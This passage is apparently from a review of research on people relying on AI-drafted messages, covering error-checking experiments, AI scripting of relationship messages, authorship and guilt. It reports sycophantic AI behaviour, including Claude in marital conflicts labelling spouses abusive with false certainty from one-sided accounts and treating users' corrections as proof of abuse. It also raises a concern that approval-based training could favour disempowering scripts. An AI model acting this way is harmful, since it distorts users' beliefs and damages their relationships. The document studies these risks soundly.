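| Either AI design, when the user gave the AI no input | 49% |

The last row covers 83 emails that the AI wrote from the incoming message alone, and it overlaps with the two rows above it. These emails account for much of the higher rate of missed points among AI-assisted replies. The other AI-assisted replies missed a key point about 17% of the time, not far above the rate for typing. When the statistical model separately estimated the effect of giving no input, full generation did not differ significantly from manual typing, but the mixed design was still worse than both.

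Drafts without input predictably did poorly, because the model had not been given the briefing and could satisfy it only by luck. More relevant to over-reliance, people sent these drafts even though the briefing was one tap away. They sent 77.8% of all replies written with full generation without editing them. They spent an average of 17 seconds on the final editing screen, although they had already seen the draft on the previous screen. They also had more to read, because replies averaged 536 characters with full generation, compared with 303 when people typed them.

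The mixed design did worst, which is odd because it involved people more by asking them to choose a response sentence by sentence. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people are more tempted to settle for a good-enough reply when suggestions load automatically at each tap. Choosing among suggestions may also feel like checking. A participant who picks the best of six answers to each sentence can make many small decisions without ever checking whether the whole reply covers what the briefing required.

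The researchers read all the replies and found that even those that ignored the briefing were mostly believable, so nothing on the screen would have warned participants of the problem. Participants rated both AI designs above manual typing for helping them write a good reply, although they felt more in control when they typed. Only 4% chose typing as their favourite method.

The paper stresses that a bad reply had no consequences and that paid participants had a reason to finish quickly, so they may have accepted more than they would outside the study. The 13% for manual typing shows how much of the problem was ordinary inattention to the briefing. People may also forget a fictional appointment more easily than a real one. The model was Llama 3 8B, a small system from 2024 that writes worse than current assistants. A better model would write smoother replies, but it would have no more information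 about the user's plans unless it could see their calendar or the user told it.

### Which errors people catch

The rule for checking depends heavily on *c*, the chance of catching an error, and a much larger experiment shows that this chance can vary widely. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw each value labelled "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written the values themselves so that they could control the errors.

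Participants corrected 82% of misspelled values, such as those with two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. But they corrected only 31% of values that were in the right place but broke one of the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. They also spent about as long on screens with correct values as on screens with wrong ones (55 and 54 seconds), so the errors did not generally make them slow down.

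Emissions tables are very different from text messages, so the percentages won't carry over, but the pattern might. Someone reading a drafted apology will probably spot a wrong name or a misspelt word. To notice that the apology concedes too little, they have to stop looking for surface errors and think about what they owe their friend.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a correction took. Half the participants only had to mark a value as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence of automation bias. However, the extra work also made people less likely to "correct" values that were already right, and their overall accuracy was no lower. Extra work seems to discourage all rejections, including mistaken ones. Messaging apps also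 make rejection more work, since sending a draft takes one tap and rejecting it means typing a message.

People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. The researchers had measured attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, so the task is unlikely to have shaped the survey answers, but sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no detectable difference, and neither did three wrong values in a row at the start, which the researchers had expected to make people more wary.

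Errors did reduce reliance in another recent experiment. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

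The difference between the experiments may come from how participants learned of the errors. Anthis and colleagues showed participants each failure and then a summary of the error rate, while Beck and colleagues left them to find the errors themselves. People who don't notice an error have no reason to check more carefully. Those who send AI-drafted messages nearly always have to find the errors themselves, because recipients rarely tell them that a message didn't sound like them.

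Even people who saw the tool fail lowered their bids only a little. If they had expected it to keep succeeding at the rate they had just watched, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on their group. Across the three groups, that value falls by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on the instructions participants would write and some people dislike gambling. But it suggests that people undervalued the reliable tool and lowered their bids too little for the unreliable one. They also didn't bid significantly less when the tool had failed at easy diagrams than when it had failed at hard ones. So a sender who sees a chatbot botch a simple birthday greeting may be no warier of its next condolence note than if it had botched something difficult.

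### Telling over-reliance from good judgment

Researchers can't measure over-reliance from acceptance rates alone, because they also need to know what the person would have done after an adequate check. If an assistant gets 80% of drafts right, a perfect checker accepts 80% of them. Someone who accepts 80% at random has the same acceptance rate, but 16% of the drafts they see are wrong ones that they send. Similarly, people who paste a chatbot's words unchanged into a real chat have delegated the wording, but they may have read every word first.

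One way to measure over-reliance is to plant errors. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had university students write a short proposal for a data analysis and gave each of them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant source of data. Students accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones. The 65% shows over-reliance, and the 16-point gap shows that acceptance depended only weakly on quality. Students whose interface required them to justify each decision in writing, a measure meant to reduce over-reliance, accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones.

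The briefings in the email study similarly supplied a fact that a reply could get wrong. Neither method is easy to use with personal messages. A researcher can plant a false reference in a proposal because anyone can look it up, but would need to know what the sender feels to plant a false feeling in an apology.

Some researchers think the standard way of measuring reliance on AI does not work for writing at all. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) points out that it comes from tasks in which a system gives a recommendation, the person accepts or rejects it, and one answer is correct. When someone writes with a chatbot, the text develops over many exchanges, and people can disagree about its quality. The paper proposes a questionnaire about how students rely on AI. A questionnaire can cover habits that logs do not record, such as asking for ideas and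 then writing alone. But people can report only the influence they have noticed, and most participants in the co-writing experiments did not notice that their assistant was slanted.

A second group of measures is based on the finished text. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) defines reliance as the proportion of the final text that came from the AI. In its experiment with 149 Indians and Americans, participants who first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values relied on it about 20% less. But most of the suggestions they received were neutral with respect to those values, so they may have been rejecting good text. A fall in the AI's share therefore doesn't prove that people were better at judging its suggestions.

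Measuring the share of a text that came from AI also misses influence that leaves no copied words. Welzel and Vincent tried to capture this influence by comparing each participant's writing with an AI suggestion on shared words, grammatical structure, meaning, and whether the sentences were positive, negative or neutral. Their 47 participants did two writing tasks about an O. Henry short story, one with a suggestion and one without. Any two people writing about the same story will overlap somewhat, so the researchers also compared the unassisted texts with the suggestion those writers had not seen.

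Seeing the AI's suggestion raised the average match in sentiment from 0.040 to 0.092, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It also slightly raised the overlap in words and structure. The effects were strongest when the AI gave a full answer. When it gave only an outline, sentiment was the only measure that rose significantly. If this holds for personal messages, a sender who takes only bullet points from a chatbot could still pick up some of its tone. However, the study was small and its tests were exploratory, and people have less reason to protect their own tone in a literary analysis than in a letter to a friend.

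Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and use "overreliance" only for cases in which adoption does harm. They consider adoption a concern when writers don't realise how far the AI has shaped their text, when it defeats the purpose of the task, or when the text misrepresents the writer's views. A personal message can easily meet all three conditions, but a similarity score can't show that it does, because a sender who agreed with every word of the draft would score just as high.

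### Apologies, breakups and condolences

None of the experiments that measured missed errors involved an emotionally sensitive message, such as an apology, a breakup or condolences. The email study came closest. Its participants answered a reunion invitation, a friend's request for proofreading and a question about a retirement gift, alongside emails about sales and server access.

The checking rule suggests that people could check such messages either more or less carefully than others. The possible harm is greater, which should make people read more closely. But checking also takes more effort. For someone who has put off an apology for a week, much of the appeal of a draft is that it spares them from dwelling on what they did, and they can't check it properly without doing so. The errors that matter most, such as an excuse that shifts the blame, also call for the kind of judgment that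 participants in the annotation experiment found hardest. Nobody has measured how often people send an AI-written apology that they would have changed on a careful reading.

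## Repeated scripting in personal relationships: dependence, regret and learning

In scripting, an AI system writes a complete message that the user sends with little or no change. Some people use it for message after message to the same partner. A sender who lets one careless apology through can usually correct it in the next message, but this is harder when the chatbot writes that message too.

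### How one script leads to the next

Suppose Tom texts Maya, "You were on your phone all through dinner again." Maya pastes this into a chatbot, says that her boss had an emergency and that Tom is always criticising her, and asks how to reply. The chatbot writes, "I feel hurt when you criticise me for doing my job. I need you to respect my work." She sends it. Tom answers, "Fine, forget it." She pastes that in too and asks what to say next.

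Maya hasn't lied, but the chatbot now has only her description of Tom, two short texts from him, and its own first script. It has no information about the other dinners she spent on her phone unless she mentions them. "Fine, forget it" fits her picture of a critical man who sulks, but Tom may only be reacting to a stiff message that didn't sound like Maya. The next script will probably be firmer. If it makes him angry, his anger goes into the conversation as further evidence against him.

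Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, makes this worse. If Maya asks a sycophantic model whether she is wrong to be upset, the answer will be no, and that answer stays in the conversation and shapes the scripts that follow. A friend would also hear only her side, but may have met Tom and so have some basis for questioning her account.

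Real conversations can follow this pattern closely. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to group conversations on Claude.ai and summarise each group. In one group, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users in conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It specified the emojis, told users when to send the message ("wait 3-4 hours") and estimated their chances. Users asked what to say before nearly every message, sent the script with few or no changes, and came straight back for the next one. To protect users' privacy, the quotations in the summaries are illustrative, not verbatim.

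Another group involved marital conflicts. Claude called spouses abusive or manipulative based on one-sided accounts, using phrases such as "100% certain", and some users relied on that judgment to write scripts for confronting their spouses. When users added context or expressed mixed feelings, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were playing down abuse. Some of these spouses may have been abusive, and their partners may have needed firm support. But a model can't determine which ones from one spouse's account, and if it treats corrections as further proof of abuse, the user has no way to correct it.

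Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which people became less willing to repair a real conflict after discussing it with a sycophantic model.

### Scripting in 1.5 million conversations

To estimate how common such patterns are, Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations that had little bearing on the user's beliefs, values or decisions, or in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", from none to severe.

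*Reality distortion potential* means that the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for example about what a partner feels. *Value judgment distortion potential* means that the user hands moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a spouse is a bad person. *Action distortion potential* arises when a user largely delegates "value-laden" actions to the AI, so their actions may not express their own values. An action is value-laden if it involves a serious ethical judgment or a major life decision, or if relationships, identity or personal values are central to it. This would include a text to a partner about a quarrel but exclude most computer code.

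The rating instructions give examples at each level of action distortion potential.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| None | The AI offers ways to approach a difficult talk with a partner, and the user picks one that suits them |
| Mild | The user asks which of three versions of a text to a friend sounds best, then combines two of them |
| Moderate | Over 12 messages, the user asks whether to text someone, what to say, whether to mention something and how long to wait |
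| Severe | Over more than 60 messages, the AI writes the user's dating profile, messages to love interests and scripts for vulnerable moments |

To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on these three scales and four related ones. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Random guesses on a four-level scale would come within one level between half and three-quarters of the time, so the 96% figure is less impressive than it looks. An error of one level also matters if it crosses the line between mild and moderate, because the main results count only conversations rated moderate or severe. Action distortion was one of the harder scales to rate. In a separate test, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that the full process rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three kinds.

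In 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, complete scripting was the most common mechanism and personal relationships were the most common target. Users very often asked outright for wording or instructions and accepted what they got. In most of these conversations, users kept delegating at a steady level, returning with each new decision, but in a substantial number they delegated more over time.

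About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The 8% includes conversations in which people received confident claims about a partner's feelings or a verdict on a spouse's character, as well as those in which they received scripts. Severe potential for action distortion was much rarer, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of all conversations.

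The researchers compare disempowerment potential, which is different from harm, to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to drugs and shapes how the patient understands their own health, but whether this disempowers the patient depends on how the doctor uses that power. The finding about scripting also results partly from the scale itself, because its instructions list personal messages written with little input from the user as an example of moderate potential. Someone who sends a chatbot's breakup text word for word could get that rating even if they meant every sentence.

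Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, including Mrinank Sharma, who led the project and did all the analysis. Anthropic has written that analyses published by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions", and outsiders can't easily repeat this one because they don't have the conversations. But the results are unflattering to the company, and the team published its rating instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots. There is more reason to doubt the claim in Anthropic's summary that AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful "in the vast majority of cases", because the paper measured risks and didn't count how often the influence helped.

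### Messages people regretted

Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualized" distortion, or signs in the conversation that a user had already adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. They detected the second kind, actualized action distortion, in 0.018% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%), or about 270 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day, the volume they use for illustration, would include about 18,000 such cases.

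In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent love interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many then expressed regret, saying things such as "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The messages often led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel.

The true rate may well be higher, because Maya's regret would count only if she returned to the same conversation to express it. She might instead tell a friend, start a new chat, or blame Tom for the quarrel and never suspect the script.

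But the figure could also include false alarms. Such cases are so rare that the researchers had only a few real examples to refine their detector with. They argue that a detector prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they scanned a larger set of conversations. Still, with at least 13,172 conversations to check, a false-alarm rate of 1% would account for about 130 of the 270 detections.

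These cases show that some people send scripts they later disown. After a text has ended in rejection, "it wasn't me" may describe the message accurately, or it may be a way to shift some of the blame. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison figure for those, so it can't show that people who use scripts regret more of their messages than people who don't.

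### Approval comes before the reply

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had already acted against their own values.

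Timing is a likely reason for the difference. When Maya first sees a script, she can judge only whether it says what she wants to say to Tom. She learns how it affects the relationship only after he reads it, and by then she may have no reason to go back and rate it. Most ratings therefore probably reflect how the sender felt before the recipient replied.

The higher approval doesn't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Someone who was desperate for the right words and got them has good reason to be pleased. The users also didn't see an alternative answer, such as one that asked what they wanted to say, so nobody knows how they would have rated it.

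Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, particularly after May 2025. This coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

Ratings can affect later conversations because AI companies use human judgments to train chatbots. In a common method, a company trains a *preference model* to predict which of several answers people would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people favour scripts that please the sender, the chatbot may learn to write more of them.

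The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They created 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt a chatbot to disempower the user, for example by asking it to make a moral decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then used "best-of-*N*" sampling, which selects the answer that the preference model scores highest out of *N*. A larger *N* represents stronger training pressure.

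To see how the test works, suppose half of Claude's answers are disempowering. A preference model that doesn't care about disempowerment will choose a disempowering answer half the time, however large *N* is. One that always avoids such answers will choose one only when all *N* are disempowering, which has a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{N}$$

With four answers that is about 6%. A preference model that always favours disempowering answers would choose one about 94% of the time.

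Like the indifferent model, Anthropic's preference model barely changed the rate of disempowering answers when its scores were used to choose between them. It therefore did not appear to favour disempowerment as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but training with it wouldn't remove the problem either. The test used artificial conversations, and the model that graded the answers was unreliable. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

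Companies now combine human feedback with other training methods, so a chatbot doesn't simply learn whatever earns a thumbs up. But when approval is part of the training signal, its timing matters. A rating collected a week after Maya sent the message could reflect Tom's reply and how she felt about having sent it, unlike one collected when the script appeared.

### Asking a companion what to do about a relationship

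Some people let AI make the decision behind a message as well as word it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied this among users of Replika and Character.AI, two services that offer AI companions. They analysed 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adults, after removing those that were only role-play. One behaviour they coded was *emotional deference*, which means giving the AI real authority over an emotionally important judgment, such as whether the user is overthinking a problem with a partner. It appeared 87 times, in 13 of the 114 histories.

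One man asked a chatbot called Psychologist whether he should keep trying to see a woman he liked or carry on with his life as it was. Another, who had just learned that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, rejected his AI companion's first replies as too generic and demanded concrete guidance. The companion then suggested that leaving might help him heal. A third user told an AI companion called Gackt that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and things went badly.

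Gackt repeatedly traced this user's difficulties to her own emotional patterns. She complained that it was blaming her but kept asking for its advice. People can therefore defer to an AI that criticises them, and making chatbots less agreeable might not stop people from handing over decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues counted 20 occasions on which emotional deference occurred alongside some sign of harm, most often dependency. Some overlap is to be expected, because their definition of harm includes depending on the AI. They also stress that their data can't show that deference caused any harm. Unhappy people may both defer more and express more distress. Half of the participants with usable timestamps had histories that covered a few hours or less, which is too short to show dependence growing.

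### People who took advice and wrote the message themselves

People who use AI for advice but write their own messages describe a more hopeful pattern. Chang Wan and Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang interviewed 26 of them, aged 19 to 30, in the summer of 2025 for *From Content to Strategy*. Twenty-one were Chinese. They were happy to use AI's wording with a boss or tutor, but with partners, friends and parents they mostly wanted ideas, because they found the wording "machine-like".

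In a quarrel, they typically began by asking AI to explain what had happened, and several said this calmed them down before they replied. One woman, whom the paper calls Coco, had lost all her money in a scam and felt that her parents blamed her for it. AI suggested that her parents had probably spoken out of concern. She later explained her feelings to them, they were understanding, and she has confided in them more since.

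Richard, who is blind, wanted to attend his grandfather's funeral, but his parents refused to let him. He thought they saw him as a burden. AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in a crowd. He became more willing to talk to them, and said this brought the family closer.

In both cases, AI guessed at other people's feelings from one side of the story, just as Claude did in the marital conflicts. But these guesses were charitable, which gave Coco and Richard a reason to talk to their parents and a chance to find out whether the guesses were right. A script that accuses Tom of disrespect makes that kind of talk less likely. Charitable guesses could also persuade someone to excuse a partner who is mistreating them, and a few participants worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems in a relationship.

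Participants valued AI partly because they thought it was neutral, whereas friends and relatives automatically took their side. They may have overestimated its neutrality. The AI had only their account, and the Claude conversations show that a model can side heavily with the user.

Some participants said they had learned skills they could use alone. Maggie, a teacher, noticed that AI's advice usually began with empathy, so she began acknowledging the other person's good intentions before politely giving her own view. Jimmy, who credited AI with helping him get together with his girlfriend, said he could now handle similar situations without it.

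About half of the participants said AI had really helped their relationships, and this group tended to use it less over time. The others saw little or no effect, but most wanted to keep using AI for comfort or for help with particular conversations. Wan and Hwang conclude that people who get successful advice may gradually stop needing it.

That conclusion rests on what people remembered and chose to tell an interviewer. Nobody checked their usage records or tested their skills. Some had cut back because they feared becoming dependent, which doesn't show that they no longer needed help. People also need less advice once a quarrel is over or a new relationship has settled down.

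The same person can learn from AI and feel replaced by it. Coco and Maggie both described benefits but also doubted themselves. Coco said that AI made her sound like a good communicator and asked, "is that really me?" She wondered whether people would accept her if she stopped using it. Maggie sometimes felt as if her partner was "dating the AI instead of themselves".

### Losing a skill or practising it

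No known study has tracked how the social skills of people who script their messages change over time, so it is unclear whether a year of scripts would make Maya worse at answering Tom at dinner, when she can't paste his words into a chatbot.

The Claude study can't show the effects of repeated scripting because Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations. Their definition of disempowerment also excludes most loss of skill. They argue that someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because losing that skill doesn't stop the person from acting on their values. Answering a partner is harder to replace, because much of it happens face to face and it is one of the main ways people work out what they want from the relationship and act on it.

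An experiment with logic puzzles gives an indirect reason for concern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked AI for help more often when asking was easier, and those who had asked did worse once they lost access to it, though weaker solvers may have asked for more help to begin with. The paper suggests that the main issue is how much people keep thinking for themselves while help is available, and that hints or a first attempt without AI might protect learning. If the same holds for messages, advice should do less damage than scripts, since the sender still has to find the words. The finding may not carry over, however, because a puzzle has a correct solution and a personal quarrel may not.

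Researchers disagree about how much is already known. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) refers to "mounting evidence" that sustained use of AI can degrade social skills, though it also says that AI may ease social anxiety or help people who lack such skills. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that two of the strongest studies suggesting that AI companions worsen social skills or replace human company, a four-week randomised trial and a 12-month panel, had no comparison group without AI. It also cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used companions to practise social interactions. Talking to a companion also differs from having AI write to a person.

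Two longer studies measured people's social lives but not their skills. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people partly accounted for this. But participants were not assigned to use a companion, and those who answered the second survey may differ from those who dropped out.

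The other study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised experiment that asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and had more in-person contact. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

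These participants used AI mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the result is weak evidence about scripting. But about 8% of the comments from the two-week group described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If Maya did the same, she would still get advice about Tom, and she would also get some practice at talking to people.

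## The sender's sense of authorship and voice

When Coco asked "is that really me?", she might have been asking who produced the words, whether they felt like hers, whether she could honestly claim to have written them, or whether they said what she meant. These questions can have different answers for the same message.

Suppose Sam has to give a toast at the wedding of his oldest friend, Leo. He tells a chatbot that Leo is always late and once drove through the night when Sam's father was dying. The chatbot writes 300 words, including the line "Leo is late for everything except the moments that matter." Sam changes two words and reads the toast aloud.

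Sam supplied the facts, but the chatbot produced nearly all the wording. He may feel no *psychological ownership*, the sense that a text is one's own, and at the microphone he may feel that he is reading someone else's speech. When an aunt praises the writing, he still claims authorship by saying it took him all week. Yet the toast does express what he means, because the line about lateness is exactly what he thinks of Leo.

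If Sam had written the whole toast himself but filled it with praise for a bride he dislikes, he could truthfully claim to be its author, but he wouldn't have meant the praise. If he had read out a poem and named the poet, he could have meant every word without claiming to have written it.

### Signing a postcard the AI wrote

The best-known evidence that people claim texts they don't feel they own is from *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), in which 30 people imagined a trip to New York and posted four postcards to a friend on a blog-style website. They wrote one card themselves. For another they could change up to 30 words of an AI-generated text, for another they chose among three AI texts, and for the last they used the single AI text they were given.

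Participants then rated who each text should belong to on a scale from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). They leaned toward the AI for all three kinds of AI-generated card. But when they filled in the website's blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for each kind. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

Personalizing the AI did not detectably increase how much participants felt the cards were theirs, even though the personalized cards were measurably closer to their own writing. Half the participants received cards from a version of GPT-3 trained on their writing, while the others were told their cards were personalized too but received stock cards. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and its statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by only about 2.4 to 1.

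In a second study, 96 people each received one postcard supposedly written by an AI and another supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. Both were actually stock AI texts. This time the website offered a menu of possible authors, and 71 people credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha. The paper interprets this as a sign that people exploit AI more readily than they exploit other people. But the gap is only eight people, and the reported test statistic looks too large for those counts.

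In the first study, under a quarter of participants credited the AI when they faced a blank author field, compared with about three-quarters in the second, where they had a menu. The studies differed in other ways too, but many people in the first probably filled in the field as they always had. A text message has no author field. The sender's name appears automatically, so mentioning the AI takes a separate and possibly awkward sentence. One participant thought that recipients "would feel offended" if they believed the sender couldn't be bothered to write.

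More recent work suggests that personalization does help a little. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, a proposal with an AI suggesting one sentence at a time, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from an AI "coach". On a seven-point scale, psychological ownership was 0.85 to 1 point lower for the two assisted tasks than for the email. Ownership was about 0.43 points higher among the half whose suggestions drew on a sample of their earlier writing. The unassisted task was always the email, so some of the drop may reflect how people feel about proposals and cover letters.

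The participants with personalized suggestions also put more AI text into their documents, by about five percentage points, yet felt more strongly that the text was theirs. An assistant trained on Sam's old messages might likewise make the toast feel more like his own without him writing any more of it.

Putting more work into a text also seems to strengthen the sender's sense that it is theirs. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people in an earlier study felt more ownership when they worked AI suggestions into a text by hand than when the software inserted them.

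### Editing a draft until it sounds right

Sam could also rewrite the chatbot's toast until it sounded like him. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested how well this works. Their 81 participants picked tasks where their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. They did half of these alone. For the rest, they typed in some details, received an AI draft, and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

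Some participants replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", or cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". One added language from a traditional Church of England eulogy. Participants judged their edited drafts as true to their style as the texts they had written alone.

A computer measure of style gave a different result. It used a model to turn each text into numbers that represented its style, rather than its meaning as in the study of Indian and American writers. Editing moved each draft toward the participant's own style more than toward other people's. But the edited drafts remained much closer to AI writing than to the participant's unassisted writing. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than what the same person wrote alone.

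The model's judgments may not be more accurate than the participants'. Nobody did the same task with and without AI, so the model was comparing, for example, someone's edited vows with their unassisted apology, which would make the match look worse than it was. People may also care about a few favourite words and a family joke, while the model picks up habits they have never noticed. The two kinds of judgment were only weakly correlated (r = 0.24). Leo, who has listened to Sam for 20 years, might be a better judge of a toast, but the study didn't include readers.

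When asked how they would want to do such writing in future, 58 participants chose to edit an AI draft, 20 chose to write alone, and 3 chose to use the AI's text unchanged.

People who rely heavily on AI sometimes notice a loss of voice. In an essay-writing experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy users of a language model rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but were about as satisfied with the result. People who used the model only for information or advice gave similar answers to those who had no model. So a sender's satisfaction with a message is poor evidence that it still sounds like them.

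### Forgetting whose idea it was

Sam knows on the wedding day which lines came from the chatbot, but he may not remember a year later. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), the research group behind the email study with briefings, tested this kind of memory over a week. They asked 184 people for 40 short ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences. For the rest, they had to paste in text from a chatbot.

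About a week later, participants saw each sentence again. They said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording.

| How the participant had worked | Correct about the idea | Correct about the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own wording | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own wording | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI wording | 64.0% | 80.0% |
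| AI idea, AI wording | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the 37.7% means that people who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually remembered the idea as theirs. They were probably guessing partly from style, taking a sentence that sounded like them as a sign that the idea was theirs too. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% said that features such as tone and grammar could help them decide. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by about 12% for ideas and 6% for wording.

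If Sam had taken the chatbot's joke about lateness and rephrased it, he might later tell Leo, and believe, that he had thought of it himself. A false claim of authorship therefore isn't always a lie. Sam would probably remember the source better than the participants did, because a toast for a best friend is more memorable than the 23rd idea of an afternoon. But someone who sends dozens of AI-assisted texts a week is more like the participants, and may not remember when a partner asks months later, "Did you write that yourself?"

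### Guilt and dishonesty

Claiming words they know came from AI seems to trouble people. *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on consumer behaviour, reports five experiments on guilt over heartfelt messages. According to the researchers' article, *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026), participants imagined sending loved ones messages such as birthday cards, emails of appreciation and love letters. They felt guiltier when they imagined that AI had written the message than when they imagined writing it themselves.

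Hass attributes the guilt to perceived dishonesty. Senders who sign an AI-written love letter take credit for words they didn't write, and Givi and colleagues call this gap between the real and apparent writer a "source-credit discrepancy". Printed greeting cards, which involve no such gap, produced no guilt. Having a friend secretly write the message produced as much guilt as using AI, so the guilt isn't specific to AI.

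People might instead feel guilty about being lazy, but two of the results count against this. Participants felt less guilty about AI-written messages that were never delivered, which take just as little work but deceive nobody. A greeting card also spares the sender from writing, though the sender still has to choose it. A more direct test would be to have participants imagine telling the recipient that AI wrote the message. If dishonesty is the whole explanation, most of the guilt should disappear.

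Hass told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that "everyone felt guilty," including people who had used AI before. But the participants were imagining a situation, and they may have described how they think a decent person ought to feel. The experiments can't show how much guilt people feel after actually sending an AI-written birthday message, or how long it lasts.

In the same story, Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggests that people imagine telling their partner that AI wrote their wedding vows, and not use AI if telling them would feel uncomfortable. This is a good test for concealment but a weaker one for sincerity, because Sam might be embarrassed to tell Leo about the chatbot even though every word of the toast is true.

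### Whether a sender has to find the words

Many people who use AI for personal messages think what matters is that they mean the words. In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) studied 131 posts, videos and articles from 2023 to 2026 about AI in romantic communication, and found that users most often described AI as a kind of translator. One person wrote that they knew they were sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive. Another said, "The feeling was already there". A third compared using AI to "picking out a nice greeting card", though a card doesn't hide the fact that someone else wrote the words.

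Wang and Luppi separate *feeling labor*, the inner work of having an emotion, from *articulation labor*, the work of putting it into language that a partner can receive. Only articulation labor can be delegated, because nobody can be sorry on someone else's behalf. If they are right, people should turn to AI most when a message is hard to word, as apologies and complaints are, and not necessarily when they feel most strongly. Their collection can't test this prediction, because it consists of public accounts, many of which they found with search terms that favour secret or disputed uses.

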